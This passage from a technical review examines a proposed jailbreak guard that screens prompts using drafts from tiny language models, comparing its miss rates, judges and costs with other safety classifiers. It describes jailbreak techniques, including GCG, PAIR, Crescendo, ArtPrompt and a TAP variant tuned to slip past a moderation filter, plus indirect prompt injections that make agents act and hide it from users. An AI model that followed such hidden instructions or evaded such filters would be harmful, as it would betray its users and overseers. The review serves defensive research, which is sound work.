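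The top figure, 0.88, looks odd for the same reason. If the formula produced it, the large model must have answered at least 88% of the GCG prompts in that comparison unsafely. Wang and colleagues ran GCG directly on 61 models, and its success rate never exceeded 74%. The requests and judges differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But either GCG was unusually successful, or Llama Guard 2 readily labeled answers unsafe, or the published rates were calculated as the appendix describes, not by the formula.

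Some attacks fail on the large model but still produce an unsafe draft. Neither definition counts these as transfer, yet the guard would block them. In the weak attack above, if 80% of the drafts for the 60 failed prompts were also unsafe, one draft per prompt would expose 80 of the 100 attacks, despite a transfer rate of 0.32. Judging a draft model therefore requires the attack's success rate on the large model, the share of unsafe drafts when the attack succeeds, and the share when it fails.

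Cai and colleagues also found that taking more drafts per prompt barely raised the transfer rate. That follows from the formula, which averages over drafts.

### How the judge changes the rate

The transfer rate is the share of attacks that break the large model multiplied by the share of those attacks whose drafts are harmful, and a lenient judge inflates both shares. If the true shares are 60% and 50%, the rate is 0.30. If the judge raises them to 80% and 75%, the rate doubles to 0.60.

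Judges can disagree far more than that. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored eight attacks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One attack translated harmful requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. In 31 of 50 selected answers from Vicuna, one of the three models, the model had only translated the request back into English.

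Llama Guard 2 is a better judge than a list of refusal phrases, so the rates from Cai and colleagues are unlikely to be wrong by that much. But small models often produce answers that different judges rate differently. Llama Guard 2 classifies answers by type of content, while the stricter judge used by Nguyen and colleagues rates whether an answer would help anyone. Cai and colleagues count OPT-125M's remark about "the largest bot ever" as unsafe, but it would score close to zero for usefulness.

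A comparison with Wang and colleagues suggests that the choice of judge matters. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, SmolLM-135M had rates above 0.7 on hacking prompts made for Llama-3-70B. Wang and colleagues optimised GCG strings directly on SmolLM-135M's chat version and got harmful answers only 40% of the time, so attacks seem to have worked better on a model they weren't made for. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since those used by Wang and colleagues include requests for legal and health advice, which small models seldom answered harmfully. The chat version may also differ from the model that Cai and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues also used a different judge, a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark of jailbreak attacks, and that probably explains some of the gap.

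A lenient judge, which counts a draft as unsafe even if it wouldn't help a criminal, can still be useful for the guard as long as it flags drafts for attacks more often than drafts for ordinary prompts. A high rate of unsafe drafts under such a judge can therefore be a good sign for detection, but it is weak evidence that the small model fails in the same way as the large one.

### Robustness matters more than size

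Cai and colleagues describe their results as transfer from large models to small ones. Two public competitions suggest that the strength of a model's defences matters more than its size. Both involved agents, language models that can act through tools such as email or a shopping site.

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and over 60,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that when the organisers tried attacks made for one model on the others, those that had worked on the more robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to work widely. Weaker models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks made for many other models. Models from the same developer also shared weaknesses.

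*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer numbers from a later competition. In 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 464 people hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its reply to the user. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

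The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the least robust, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacks that had broken Qwen succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but some of the asymmetry can be explained without this. Of all the attacks in the set, whichever model they came from, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, so an attack from Opus 4.5 already had a good chance of working on it. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which probably made attacks look more transferable than if people had written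 them for one model alone. The sample of 44 attacks is also small.

The direction of transfer is encouraging for a draft-model guard, because the draft model usually has weaker defences. But the weak models in these competitions were not small. Qwen3 VL has 235 billion parameters and could follow a complicated attack that a small draft model might not. The percentages also can't be used as jailbreak rates, because they measure harmful actions by agents rather than harmful answers.

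Size is a poor guide to vulnerability among smaller models too. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.11) between size and average attack success rate across their 59 small models. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, the larger Llama and Qwen models gave fewer harmful answers than the smaller ones, but the largest Gemma model gave the most of all.

*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports higher jailbreak success rates for larger models when related models are compared. The average success rate of five attacks rose from 34% for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model to 50% for the three-billion-parameter one, and from 7% for the smaller of two small Llama models to 24% for the larger. The paper nevertheless concludes from its tests of 13 small models that security improves with size.

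Many small models are easy to break, but some are harder, so a provider can't assume that every small model will work for drafting. Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average against 61% of the small models they tested. But attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the six small models that Cai and colleagues tried, succeeded only 29% of the time on average.

### When one model fails and the others don't

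In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models. Of these, 159 drew one from a single model and only 18 from all seven, so a label on the prompt alone cannot show which model will answer harmfully.

One model's harmful answer to a prompt is strong evidence that another model will give one too, although about half the time the other model does not. The seven models gave 1,535 harmful answers to the 509 prompts, about three per prompt. So when one model gave a harmful answer, a randomly chosen other model also did between 46% and 59% of the time, depending on how the failures were spread over the remaining prompts. For a random prompt in the corpus, the chance that a randomly chosen model would give a harmful answer was under 4%.

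In a draft-model guard, such an error either misses an attack or blocks a prompt needlessly, and the balance depends on which model gives harmful answers more often. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the prompts, and Gemma 3 27B to 6.2%. Even if every prompt that broke Llama also broke Gemma, Llama's harmful answers could reveal at most about 27% of Gemma's failures. Using Llama as the draft model for Gemma would therefore save compute but miss most of Gemma's harmful answers. If Gemma were the draft model for Llama, its answers could in principle reveal all of Llama's failures, but most of the warnings would be about prompts that Llama handles safely.

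The draft model's family also matters. For 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful answers and none of the other four did. A draft model from another family would probably miss such prompts, unless it had so little safety training that it answered nearly everything.

None of this directly tests the guard that Cai and colleagues built, because the prompts were not optimised jailbreaks. Optimised jailbreaks could transfer better, because the search selects prompts that strongly suppress refusal, or they could transfer worse, because the search relies on quirks of one model. Also, unlike the seven models, OPT-125M has not learned to refuse, so it may produce unsafe drafts for many prompts that only one of the seven would answer. A direct test would require adding OPT-125M's answers to the corpus and counting how many of each model's failures they reveal.

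### When the draft model doesn't understand the prompt

Even a weakly defended draft model won't produce unsafe drafts if it can't follow a complicated prompt. Its drafts will be harmless nonsense, and the guard will let the attack through at any threshold.

Wang and colleagues give the best evidence of this gap, because they ran the same attacks on very small and somewhat larger models. Their models include five of the six draft models that Cai and colleagues tested. The first four rows of the table show four of these, and the last two show larger models for comparison:

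| Model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 49% | 40% | 56% | 1% | 24% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 47% | 31% | 61% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13% | 56% | 51% | 59% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 43% | 66% | 30% | 47% |
| StableLM-2-12B | 19% | 59% | 76% | 86% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 67% | 73% | 10% | 46% |

Crescendo is a multi-turn attack that opens with harmless conversation and gradually steers the model towards the forbidden request. Compared with a plain request, it roughly doubled the success rate on the two largest models and halved it on the two smallest.

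Wang and colleagues scored how relevant each answer was to the attacker's goal. The model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, so the tiny models were not resisting these attacks in any useful sense. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to give fewer harmful answers to plain requests (a correlation of −0.71), but Crescendo attacks tended to succeed more often against them (+0.54).

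AutoDAN wraps a request in a long scenario. Even when Wang and colleagues aimed it directly at SmolLM-135M, it succeeded on only one of 70 questions. Within the SmolLM2 family, its success rate rose from 0% at 135 million parameters to 34% at 360 million and 61% at 1.7 billion. Small models' failure to understand these long prompts is therefore another plausible reason for AutoDAN's low transfer rates, alongside weak attacks on the large model and prompts tailored to it.

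Draft models are also limited in how much text they can read at once. SmolLM-135M can read about 2,000 tokens, while the version of Phi-3-medium that Cai and colleagues used as a target can read 128,000. If a harmful request appears after 10,000 tokens of harmless text, SmolLM-135M cannot read the whole prompt at once. Being able to read more text also makes a model easier to attack than an otherwise similar one. AutoDAN succeeded on 17% of questions with the 4,000-token version of Phi-3-mini and on 33% with the 128,000-token version.

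**Encoded prompts.** ArtPrompt replaces the most incriminating word of a request with a picture made of text characters, which the model has to recognise. Yi and colleagues found that TinyLlama-1.1B gave harmful answers to 64% of plain harmful questions but only 9% of ArtPrompt's. When they read the answers, they found meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the judge had labelled harmless. MiniCPM3, which has four billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 14% of plain questions and 42% of ArtPrompt's. The attack didn't always work on larger models, though. It succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

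Small models can also misread a word because of a much smaller change. One defence tested by Wang and colleagues splits the prompt into tokens in an unusual way. MobiLlama-1B then misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant, harmless answer.

**Other languages.** When Yi and colleagues translated harmful questions into several languages, TinyLlama's rate of harmful answers fell from 64% to 20%. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in models that officially support only English. Those models gave fewer harmful answers in Swahili and Bengali than in Chinese or Italian, probably because they had seen so little Swahili and Bengali text. A large multilingual model would understand all four languages. However, Nguyen and colleagues, using a strict judge, found that translation into rare languages very rarely succeeded, even on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The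 draft model's failure to produce a harmful answer matters only when the target model understands the request and agrees to it.

The gap between breaking a large model and producing an unsafe draft may be widest for prompts that use tools, although none of these studies tested a tiny draft model on such prompts. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read. OPT-125M has no mailbox and was never trained to use one, so it would probably just continue the text. A content guard might not flag even a draft that copied the attack perfectly, because marking an email as read is harmful only in context.

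The gap should matter less for PAIR, which rewrites requests in readable English. It succeeded on more than half of the questions against each of the four small models in the table. But Wang and colleagues adapted the prompts to each model, so these are not transfer rates. Transfer rates for PAIR prompts made for a large model would help show how well the guard handles fluent attacks that a small model can probably understand.

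One possible remedy is for the guard to check whether a draft is relevant to the prompt and, if it isn't, send the prompt to a more capable draft model. The voting rule counts an irrelevant draft as a vote for letting the prompt through, even though it is a sign that the prompt was too hard for the draft model. With a draft model as weak as OPT-125M, the guard might have to resend ordinary prompts so often that using a small model would save little.

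An attacker who knows about the draft model could also look for prompts that break the target while keeping the drafts harmless. Cai and colleagues argue that the two models' different vocabularies make this search difficult, but they did not test the guard against attackers who try it.

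## How well the draft-model guard detects attacks, and at what cost

The guard can block an attack even if most of its drafts are harmless, so transfer rates don't show how many attacks it catches. Cai and colleagues measured this directly, along with the time each block takes and the share of benign prompts that get through.

### How Cai and colleagues ran the test

The attacks were GCG and AutoDAN prompts made for the same three target models as before: Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. OPT-125M or SmolLM-135M generated 20 drafts per prompt, and the threshold was τ = 0.15, so four unsafe drafts were enough to block a prompt.

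Cai and colleagues compared the guard with three existing ones. The first was a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Its threshold was a perplexity of 175.6, which means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among about 176 equally likely tokens. The other two used Llama Guard 2, one with the prompt alone and the other with both the prompt and the target model's answer.

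Let $B(p)$ be 1 if a guard blocks prompt $p$ and 0 if it lets it through, and let $T(p)$ be the time it takes to decide. For $N$ attack prompts $a_i$ and $M$ benign prompts $h_j$, the three measures are

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - B(a_i)\bigr)$$

$$\text{time to block} = \frac{\sum_i T(a_i)\,B(a_i)}{\sum_i B(a_i)}, \qquad \text{benign accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - B(h_j)\bigr)$$

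The time measure covers only attacks the guard caught. It leaves out missed attacks and all benign prompts, which make up most of the traffic on an ordinary service.

### Miss rates

When OPT-125M wrote the drafts, the miss rate was on average 32.37% lower than when Llama Guard 2 read only the prompt. With SmolLM-135M, it was 28.96% lower. The 32.37% figure is the unweighted average of a 57% reduction for GCG prompts and a 7.74% reduction for AutoDAN prompts, so most of the improvement comes from GCG. This fits the idea that the guard relies on attacks transferring to the draft model, because GCG prompts transferred to the small models much better than AutoDAN prompts did.

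Cai and colleagues don't say whether these reductions in miss rate are relative or in percentage points. They are probably relative, because the time savings reported alongside them are. Llama Guard 2 missed 28.4% of the AutoDAN prompts made for Llama-3-70B when it read only the prompt. A relative reduction of 7.74% would lower that to 26.2%, while a reduction of 7.74 percentage points would lower it to 20.7%.

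The draft-model guard also had a lower average miss rate than Llama Guard 2 reading the target's own answer, by 17.38% with OPT-125M and 13.88% with SmolLM-135M. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives 17.38% as a time saving.) The first figure has a standard deviation of 44.65%, so large that the drafts must have done worse in at least one comparison. If every reduction were between 0 and 100%, an average of 17.38% would allow a standard deviation of at most about 38%, or about 42% using the small-sample formula for six comparisons, one for each pair of attack and target. Cai and colleagues report that the drafts did consistently better for Llama-3-70B, so the worse results must come from Qwen1.5-72B, Phi-3-medium or both.

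It is surprising that drafts from a 125-million-parameter model could beat the answer they are meant to predict. Cai and colleagues suggest that several drafts give a stronger signal than one answer. This may partly explain the result, but the way the researchers count misses could also produce it.

### When a refusal counts as a miss

The formula records a miss even if the target refuses an attack and the guard rightly labels that refusal safe.

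How much this matters depends on how many of the attack prompts failed on their targets. GCG and AutoDAN normally stop when an attack succeeds, but Cai and colleagues kept them running to collect prompts from every step of the search. They do not mention removing the failed prompts. Early prompts in a search often fail, so the test set could contain many prompts that the target refused.

For example, suppose the target refuses 60 of 100 attack prompts and complies with the other 40:

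| | Guard reading the target's answer | Draft-model guard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of the 40 attacks that work | 38 | 32 |
| Blocked, of the 60 that the target refuses | 0 | 48 |
| Miss rate by the formula | 62% | 20% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 2 | 8 |

The draft-model guard has less than a third of the other guard's miss rate, yet lets through four times as many harmful answers.

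The problem is worse in this study because the transfer experiments also used Llama Guard 2 to decide whether an attack on the large model had succeeded. The guard that reads the large model's answer is the same classifier with the same input, so by the study's own standard it catches every successful attack and misses only failed ones. Any extra prompts that the draft-model guard blocks are ones whose real answers Llama Guard 2 classified as safe.

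Some of those answers may still have been harmful, since Llama Guard 2 is not very good at judging answers to disguised prompts. In those cases, checking the drafts caught something that checking the answers missed. Counting these cases would require a separate judge. Cai and colleagues already have the large models' answers to all 30,000 prompts, so they could have another classifier, or people, label a sample.

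The formula makes more sense if the aim is to detect harmful prompts, whichever model answers them. A provider may want to block even an attack that would have failed, to save computing power or identify an abusive user. But then the guard that reads the target's answer is a poor comparison, because it judges the answer rather than the prompt.

### Evidence from studies that count both

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, reported how many attacks got past each guard and also how many ended in a harmful answer. They used 100 prompts per attack against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of one of the targets in the draft-model test:

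| Guard | GCG prompts let through | GCG prompts with a harmful result | AutoDAN prompts let through | AutoDAN prompts with a harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 38% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Llama Guard, with the answer | 96% | 9% | 99% | 2% |
| WildGuard, prompt only | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| WildGuard, with the answer | 92% | 5% | 99% | 1% |

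When Llama Guard is given the model's answer, it lets through 96% of GCG prompts instead of 38%, but slightly fewer attacks end in harm. The model's answers to 87 of the 96 GCG prompts it let through were harmless. The miss rate that Cai and colleagues use would count all 96 as misses, which would make the guard seem much worse with the answer than without it.

In the table, though, Llama Guard read the answers and stopped only four of the 13 GCG attacks that had succeeded without any guard. WildGuard did better on both measures when it read only the prompts.

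How well an answer check appears to work can depend heavily on the target model. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten attacks against seven models, with six filters placed before and after each model. Llama Guard flagged about the same share of AutoDAN prompts for Llama-2-7B (65%) as for Mistral-7B (67%), but it flagged 28% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 81% of Mistral-7B's. AutoDAN succeeded 17% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 98% of the time on Mistral-7B, so many more of Mistral-7B's answers were harmful. Testing only Llama-2-7B would therefore make checking answers look less effective than checking prompts, while testing only Mistral-7B would make it look more effective.

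Xin and colleagues also split their results for Mistral-7B by whether the attack succeeded. Among successful AutoDAN attacks, Llama Guard flagged roughly 70% of the prompts and 92% of the answers. For ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it in a task such as completing code, it flagged 88% of the prompts and 93% of the answers. For TAP, which searches through many rewordings of a request, it flagged more of the prompts (88%) than the answers (70%). The split is only approximate, because it implies a somewhat lower success rate for AutoDAN than the study's main table does.

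*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from reading answers. It selected attacks that had drawn unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of these attacks when it read only the prompt, and it caught only 13.7% of the missed attacks when it then read the answers. Because that second test covered only attacks Llama Guard 4 had already missed, the 13.7% is weak evidence of how well it classifies answers in general. Still, the answer check is sometimes weak even when every attack in the test has succeeded. The drafts' advantage in the results from Cai and colleagues may therefore be partly real, but its size is unknown.

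### What the test left out

**Fluent attacks.** Cai and colleagues generated prompts with PAIR, which are hard to tell from ordinary prompts because they are in readable English, but reported no detection results for them. When Xin and colleagues aimed PAIR at GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 38% of the prompts and 25% of the answers, and 48% of the attacks got past both checks. Chang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, checking both prompts and answers, caught between 49% and 67% of PAIR attacks, depending on the target. Results for the draft-model guard on PAIR would have been some of the most useful, because there is more room for improvement on PAIR than on GCG and small models can often understand PAIR's prompts.

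The 30,000 attack prompts amount to far fewer independent tests, because they all came from 50 harmful requests and successive steps of one search can produce nearly identical prompts. Cai and colleagues picked OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M because these models had responded most often to attacks on the same requests and targets, so they might do less well on new requests.

The draft-model guard let through 98% of benign prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2, but these prompts were everyday tasks from Just-Eval. Xin and colleagues used a harder set that paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless requests, and OpenAI's o3, which they used as a filter, flagged 14%. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that caught nearly every attack, flagged all the harmless requests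 too.

Other borderline prompts cause less trouble. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 1.37% of ordinary instructions and 2.20% of the harmless but unsafe-looking prompts in OR-Bench. Llama Guard itself may therefore classify sensitive questions reasonably well, but no one has measured how often OPT-125M would answer them with an unsafe draft.

The three target models date from 2024. When Zhang and colleagues ran similar attacks against the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it gave very few harmful answers even without a guard. A provider today would want to know how well the draft-model guard detects the attacks that still work on the provider's own model, and those attacks may be too complicated for a tiny draft model to follow.

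Giving the two models different vocabularies may not protect the guard, because some attacks don't need gradients from either model. Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept rewording a request until the answer was harmful and also got past OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised TAP's success rate against the filter from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter, while the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. An attacker could try the same approach on a draft-model guard without knowing which draft model it uses, by rewording the request each time it is refused.

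### Guards that need no drafts

Llama Guard 2 is a weak baseline by current standards. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard, given only the prompt, let through just 2% of GCG and AutoDAN prompts. GuardReasoner, which generates reasoning before it classifies, let through 0% of GCG prompts and 1% of AutoDAN prompts. SelfGrader, which prompts the target model to grade a prompt's harmfulness and uses the probability of each grade, let through 2% and 0% respectively, and blocked 1.91% of benign prompts. Because these guards miss so few attacks without drafts, drafts could add very little on GCG and AutoDAN, the two attacks that Cai and colleagues tested.

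Drafts might still help with other attacks. WildGuard let through half of the prompts from DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking parts. It also let through 81% of harmful requests in Bengali and 96% of those from ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns. But OPT-125M would probably do poorly on DrAttack and Bengali too, and Cai and colleagues tested only single prompts, not multi-turn attacks like ActorAttack.

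Low miss rates on well-known attacks may also partly reflect guards having seen those attacks in training. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. A guard that has only learned what jailbreaks look like will miss a new style of jailbreak. The best argument for drafts may be that a draft that spells out the harmful content would look much the same whatever the attack. Running the draft-model guard and WildGuard on attacks newer than both would test this.

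Some filters rely so much on an attack's style that they miss undisguised requests. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests from early 2025 on a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. Two filters, Prompt Guard and LLM Guard, caught none of the direct requests in some categories, including malware. Several filters flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Asking a large general-purpose model whether a prompt was harmful worked better than any of the specialised filters. Llama Guard is less prone to missing undisguised harmful requests, and caught 96% of them in the study by Xin and colleagues. Asking a capable model a single question is an obvious alternative to generating 20 drafts with a tiny one, but Cai and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

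### Time and computing power

The draft-model guard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to block an attack. Llama Guard 2 took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when it checked the prompt alone, and up to 334 seconds when it waited for the target model's answer. For AutoDAN attacks on Llama-3-70B, using drafts instead of the target's answers cut the time from 101.6 seconds to under one second. On average, OPT-125M's drafts cut the time by 95.43% compared with waiting for the target's answer.

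Almost all of that saving comes from not running the target, so it shrinks if the target runs faster. If a commercial service could produce the same answer in ten seconds, a one-second draft check would save 90% of the time, but only on prompts that the guard blocks.

Benign prompts must go through both stages. Cai and colleagues put the extra delay at 0.59%, which is one second in about 170. On a service that answers in ten seconds, an extra second would add 10%. People used to seeing a chatbot's first words almost immediately would notice the delay even more, because the target model can't start responding until the guard has processed the drafts.

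A short delay can still involve a lot of computation. Llama Guard 2 has to read all 20 drafts, which would take six seconds one after another at 0.3 seconds each. It finishes much sooner because the processor handles many drafts in parallel. This works well when the processor serves only one user, as in this test, but a busy server has less spare capacity.

A model performs about one multiplication per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose the guard's instructions, the prompt and a draft total 500 tokens. A guard with eight billion parameters would need about 80 trillion multiplications to read 20 such texts. A target with 70 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion to read a 100-token prompt and write a 500-token answer. The guard would do nearly twice as much arithmetic as the model it protects, while OPT-125M's share of the work would be tiny.

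This comparison makes the guard look somewhat worse than it is, because processors handle input text far more efficiently than they generate new text. The provider could also process the instructions and the prompt once and reuse the result for every draft. If those made up 400 of the 500 tokens, the guard's total would fall to about 19 trillion. Using fewer drafts would also lower the total, but using a smaller draft model would barely change it.

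### What 1,000 requests would cost

Whether the guard saves money depends on how many requests are attacks. Suppose the target takes ten seconds to answer, Llama Guard 2 takes 0.35 seconds to read one text, and the whole draft stage takes one second. The prompt-only guard catches 60% of attacks and the draft-model guard 80%, and both block 2% of benign prompts.

| For 1,000 requests | 10 attacks | 200 attacks |
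|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, prompt-only guard | 6 | 120 |
| Attacks blocked, draft-model guard | 8 | 160 |
| Benign prompts blocked, either guard | 20 | 16 |
| Processing time, prompt-only guard | 10,090 s | 8,990 s |
| Processing time, draft-model guard | 10,720 s | 9,240 s |
| Processing time, guard reading the target's answer | 10,350 s | 10,350 s |

Generating the drafts takes 1,000 seconds in both columns, and each blocked prompt saves ten seconds. With only ten attacks, the draft-model guard takes the most time of the three. It saves 80 seconds by blocking attacks and 200 by wrongly blocking harmless prompts. With 200 attacks, it takes less time than checking the target's answers but more than checking only the prompts.

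Under these assumptions, drafts become cheaper than answer checks once the guard blocks more than 6.5% of all requests. The real threshold may be lower, because a second on the hardware that runs a large model usually costs more than a second on a single processor. Attacks probably make up far less than 6.5% of requests to a public chatbot, but they might exceed that share on a service under sustained attack.

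The extra time per additional attack caught varies even more. In the first column, adding drafts takes 630 seconds longer than the prompt-only guard and catches two more attacks, or 315 seconds for each. In the second column, it takes 250 seconds longer and catches 40 more, or about six seconds for each.

False alarms also matter most when attacks are rare. With ten attacks per 1,000 requests, the draft-model guard blocks 28 prompts, of which only eight (29%) are attacks. With 200 attacks per 1,000, 91% of the blocked prompts are attacks. With just one, about 4% would be, so the guard would block 25 benign prompts for every attack it stopped. If accuracy on benign prompts were 95%, the other figure Cai and colleagues give, then at ten attacks per 1,000 requests the guard would block about 50 benign prompts instead of 20 to catch the same eight attacks.

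Commercial systems have to do much better than this. Anthropic's most recent classifier refused 0.05% of real traffic in its month-long trial. If a draft-model guard blocked benign prompts at that rate and caught eight of the ten attacks, it would block one benign prompt for every 16 attacks it stopped.

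## Other classifiers that read a model's own answer

A draft-model guard can catch an attack only if the small model reacts to it. A provider can avoid relying on the small model by using evidence from the target model instead, but the target must then start processing the prompt before the guard can decide. Methods differ in how much of the target's answer they need, from all of it to none.

### Checking a finished answer

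The early methods ran only after the target model had finished its answer. LLM Self Defense, from 2023, puts that answer into a new prompt and asks a language model whether the text is harmful. The check needs no training. It leaves out the user's prompt, so a disguise in the prompt cannot mislead it directly, but it would also have trouble with coded answers like the one about "winter's breath", which make sense only alongside the prompt.

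Backtranslation, from 2024, uses a language model to read the target's answer and guess what request would have produced it. The target then receives this guess as a new prompt, and if it refuses, the service refuses the original request too. The attacker has little control over the wording of the guess, which is usually plainer than the jailbreak prompt. But the target has to write a full answer before the check can begin, and the check fails if the target would comply even with the plain request.

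### Answer-Then-Check

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Answer-Then-Check, a method that trains the target model to check its own intended answer. The target begins each response with a one-to-five-sentence summary of the answer it would give, compares the summary with a set of safety rules, and then writes either a full answer or a refusal. Tags mark the summary and the safety analysis so that the provider can hide them from the user.

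Suppose a prompt hides a request for a phishing email in a story about a copywriting contest. The summary might leave out the contest and describe only a plan to pose as a bank and ask customers for their passwords. The analysis can then match that plan to a rule against fraud. A draft-model guard relies on the same effect, but this method takes its text from the model that will answer the user, and uses a few sentences instead of 20 drafts.

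Most chat models would refuse harmful requests, so Cao and colleagues had Dolphin, a model trained without refusals, answer the harmful prompts in their training set. They kept only the answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. Other models summarised these answers and wrote the safety analyses. The largest group in the final set of 80,426 examples is 29,072 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which teach the model not to refuse a prompt merely because it looks like an attack.

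The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The average covers plain requests and seven attacks. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from the XSTest benchmark that the model answered.

| Version of the model | Safe under PAIR | Safe under TAP | Safe under ReNeLLM | Average safe | Harmless questions answered |
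|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 42% | 66% | 50% | 93.6% |
| Original, with Llama Guard checking its answers | 51% | 66% | 93% | 78% | 93.6% |
| Trained on similar prompts without the check | 33% | 60% | 68% | 72% | 94.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check | 70% | 85% | 88% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 99.2% |

Llama Guard 3 also supplied the reward for the reinforcement learning, so it is a poor judge of the last version. Two other judges gave that version average scores of 98% and over 99%, which makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to get high scores from Llama Guard.

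The results for the separate guard, Llama Guard, are puzzling. It both filtered the answers and judged the result, apparently in the same version, yet as a judge it classified about half of the answers under PAIR as unsafe. It must have received different inputs in the two roles, perhaps the disguised prompt when filtering and the plain request when judging. If so, a disguised prompt can mislead a guard even when the guard's input includes the harmful answer, which would affect a draft-model guard too.

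Some of the improvement comes from training on jailbreaks rather than from writing a summary. To separate the two effects, Cao and colleagues trained a version of Answer-Then-Check on 63,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain and disguised requests. It resisted several attacks better than a model trained on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without the check. They also built a version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about the safety rules before it answers but does not plan an answer first. On two attacks, that model responded safely 90.0% of the time, and Answer-Then-Check before reinforcement learning did so 93.3% of the time. Reasoning about the prompt therefore accounted for most of the effect, and planning an answer added a little.

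For harmful requests, the reinforcement learning also rewards the model for a safe summary, as well as for a safe final answer. A model trained this way should increasingly plan a harmless answer from the start, leaving little for the check to catch. That is good for safety and lets a provider reveal the reasoning, but it makes the near-perfect results weaker evidence for the value of reading a candid draft.

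The extra text slows the model on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-7B took 58 seconds to answer a set of maths problems without the check and 77 seconds with it. A variant that skips the check on ordinary questions took 62 seconds. On harmful requests, the check cut the time from 177 seconds to 46, because refusals are much shorter than a jailbroken model's answers. The training also slightly reduced Llama's average score on maths, coding and general knowledge, from 61.9% to 59.8%, or to 57.6% with reinforcement learning.

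A model that checks its own plan can do more than block a prompt about self-harm, whereas a draft-model guard would only refuse. Cao and colleagues included 524 training examples about self-harm in which the final answer offers support instead of a refusal. Two language models compared the trained model's responses with those of a separate guard and preferred the trained model's in 70% to 83% of cases.

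The same experiments also give some evidence on whether fluent attacks transfer between models. Cao and colleagues gave the original Llama and Qwen models PAIR prompts made for GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard classified 65% of Llama's answers and 78% of Qwen's as unsafe, compared with 37% and 40% for the HarmBench classifier. Either pair of rates would probably be high enough for a guard that takes 20 drafts. But using these models to write the drafts would lose much of the saving in computation, because they have 7 to 8 billion parameters, about sixty times as many as OPT-125M.

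### Sampling the target's refusals

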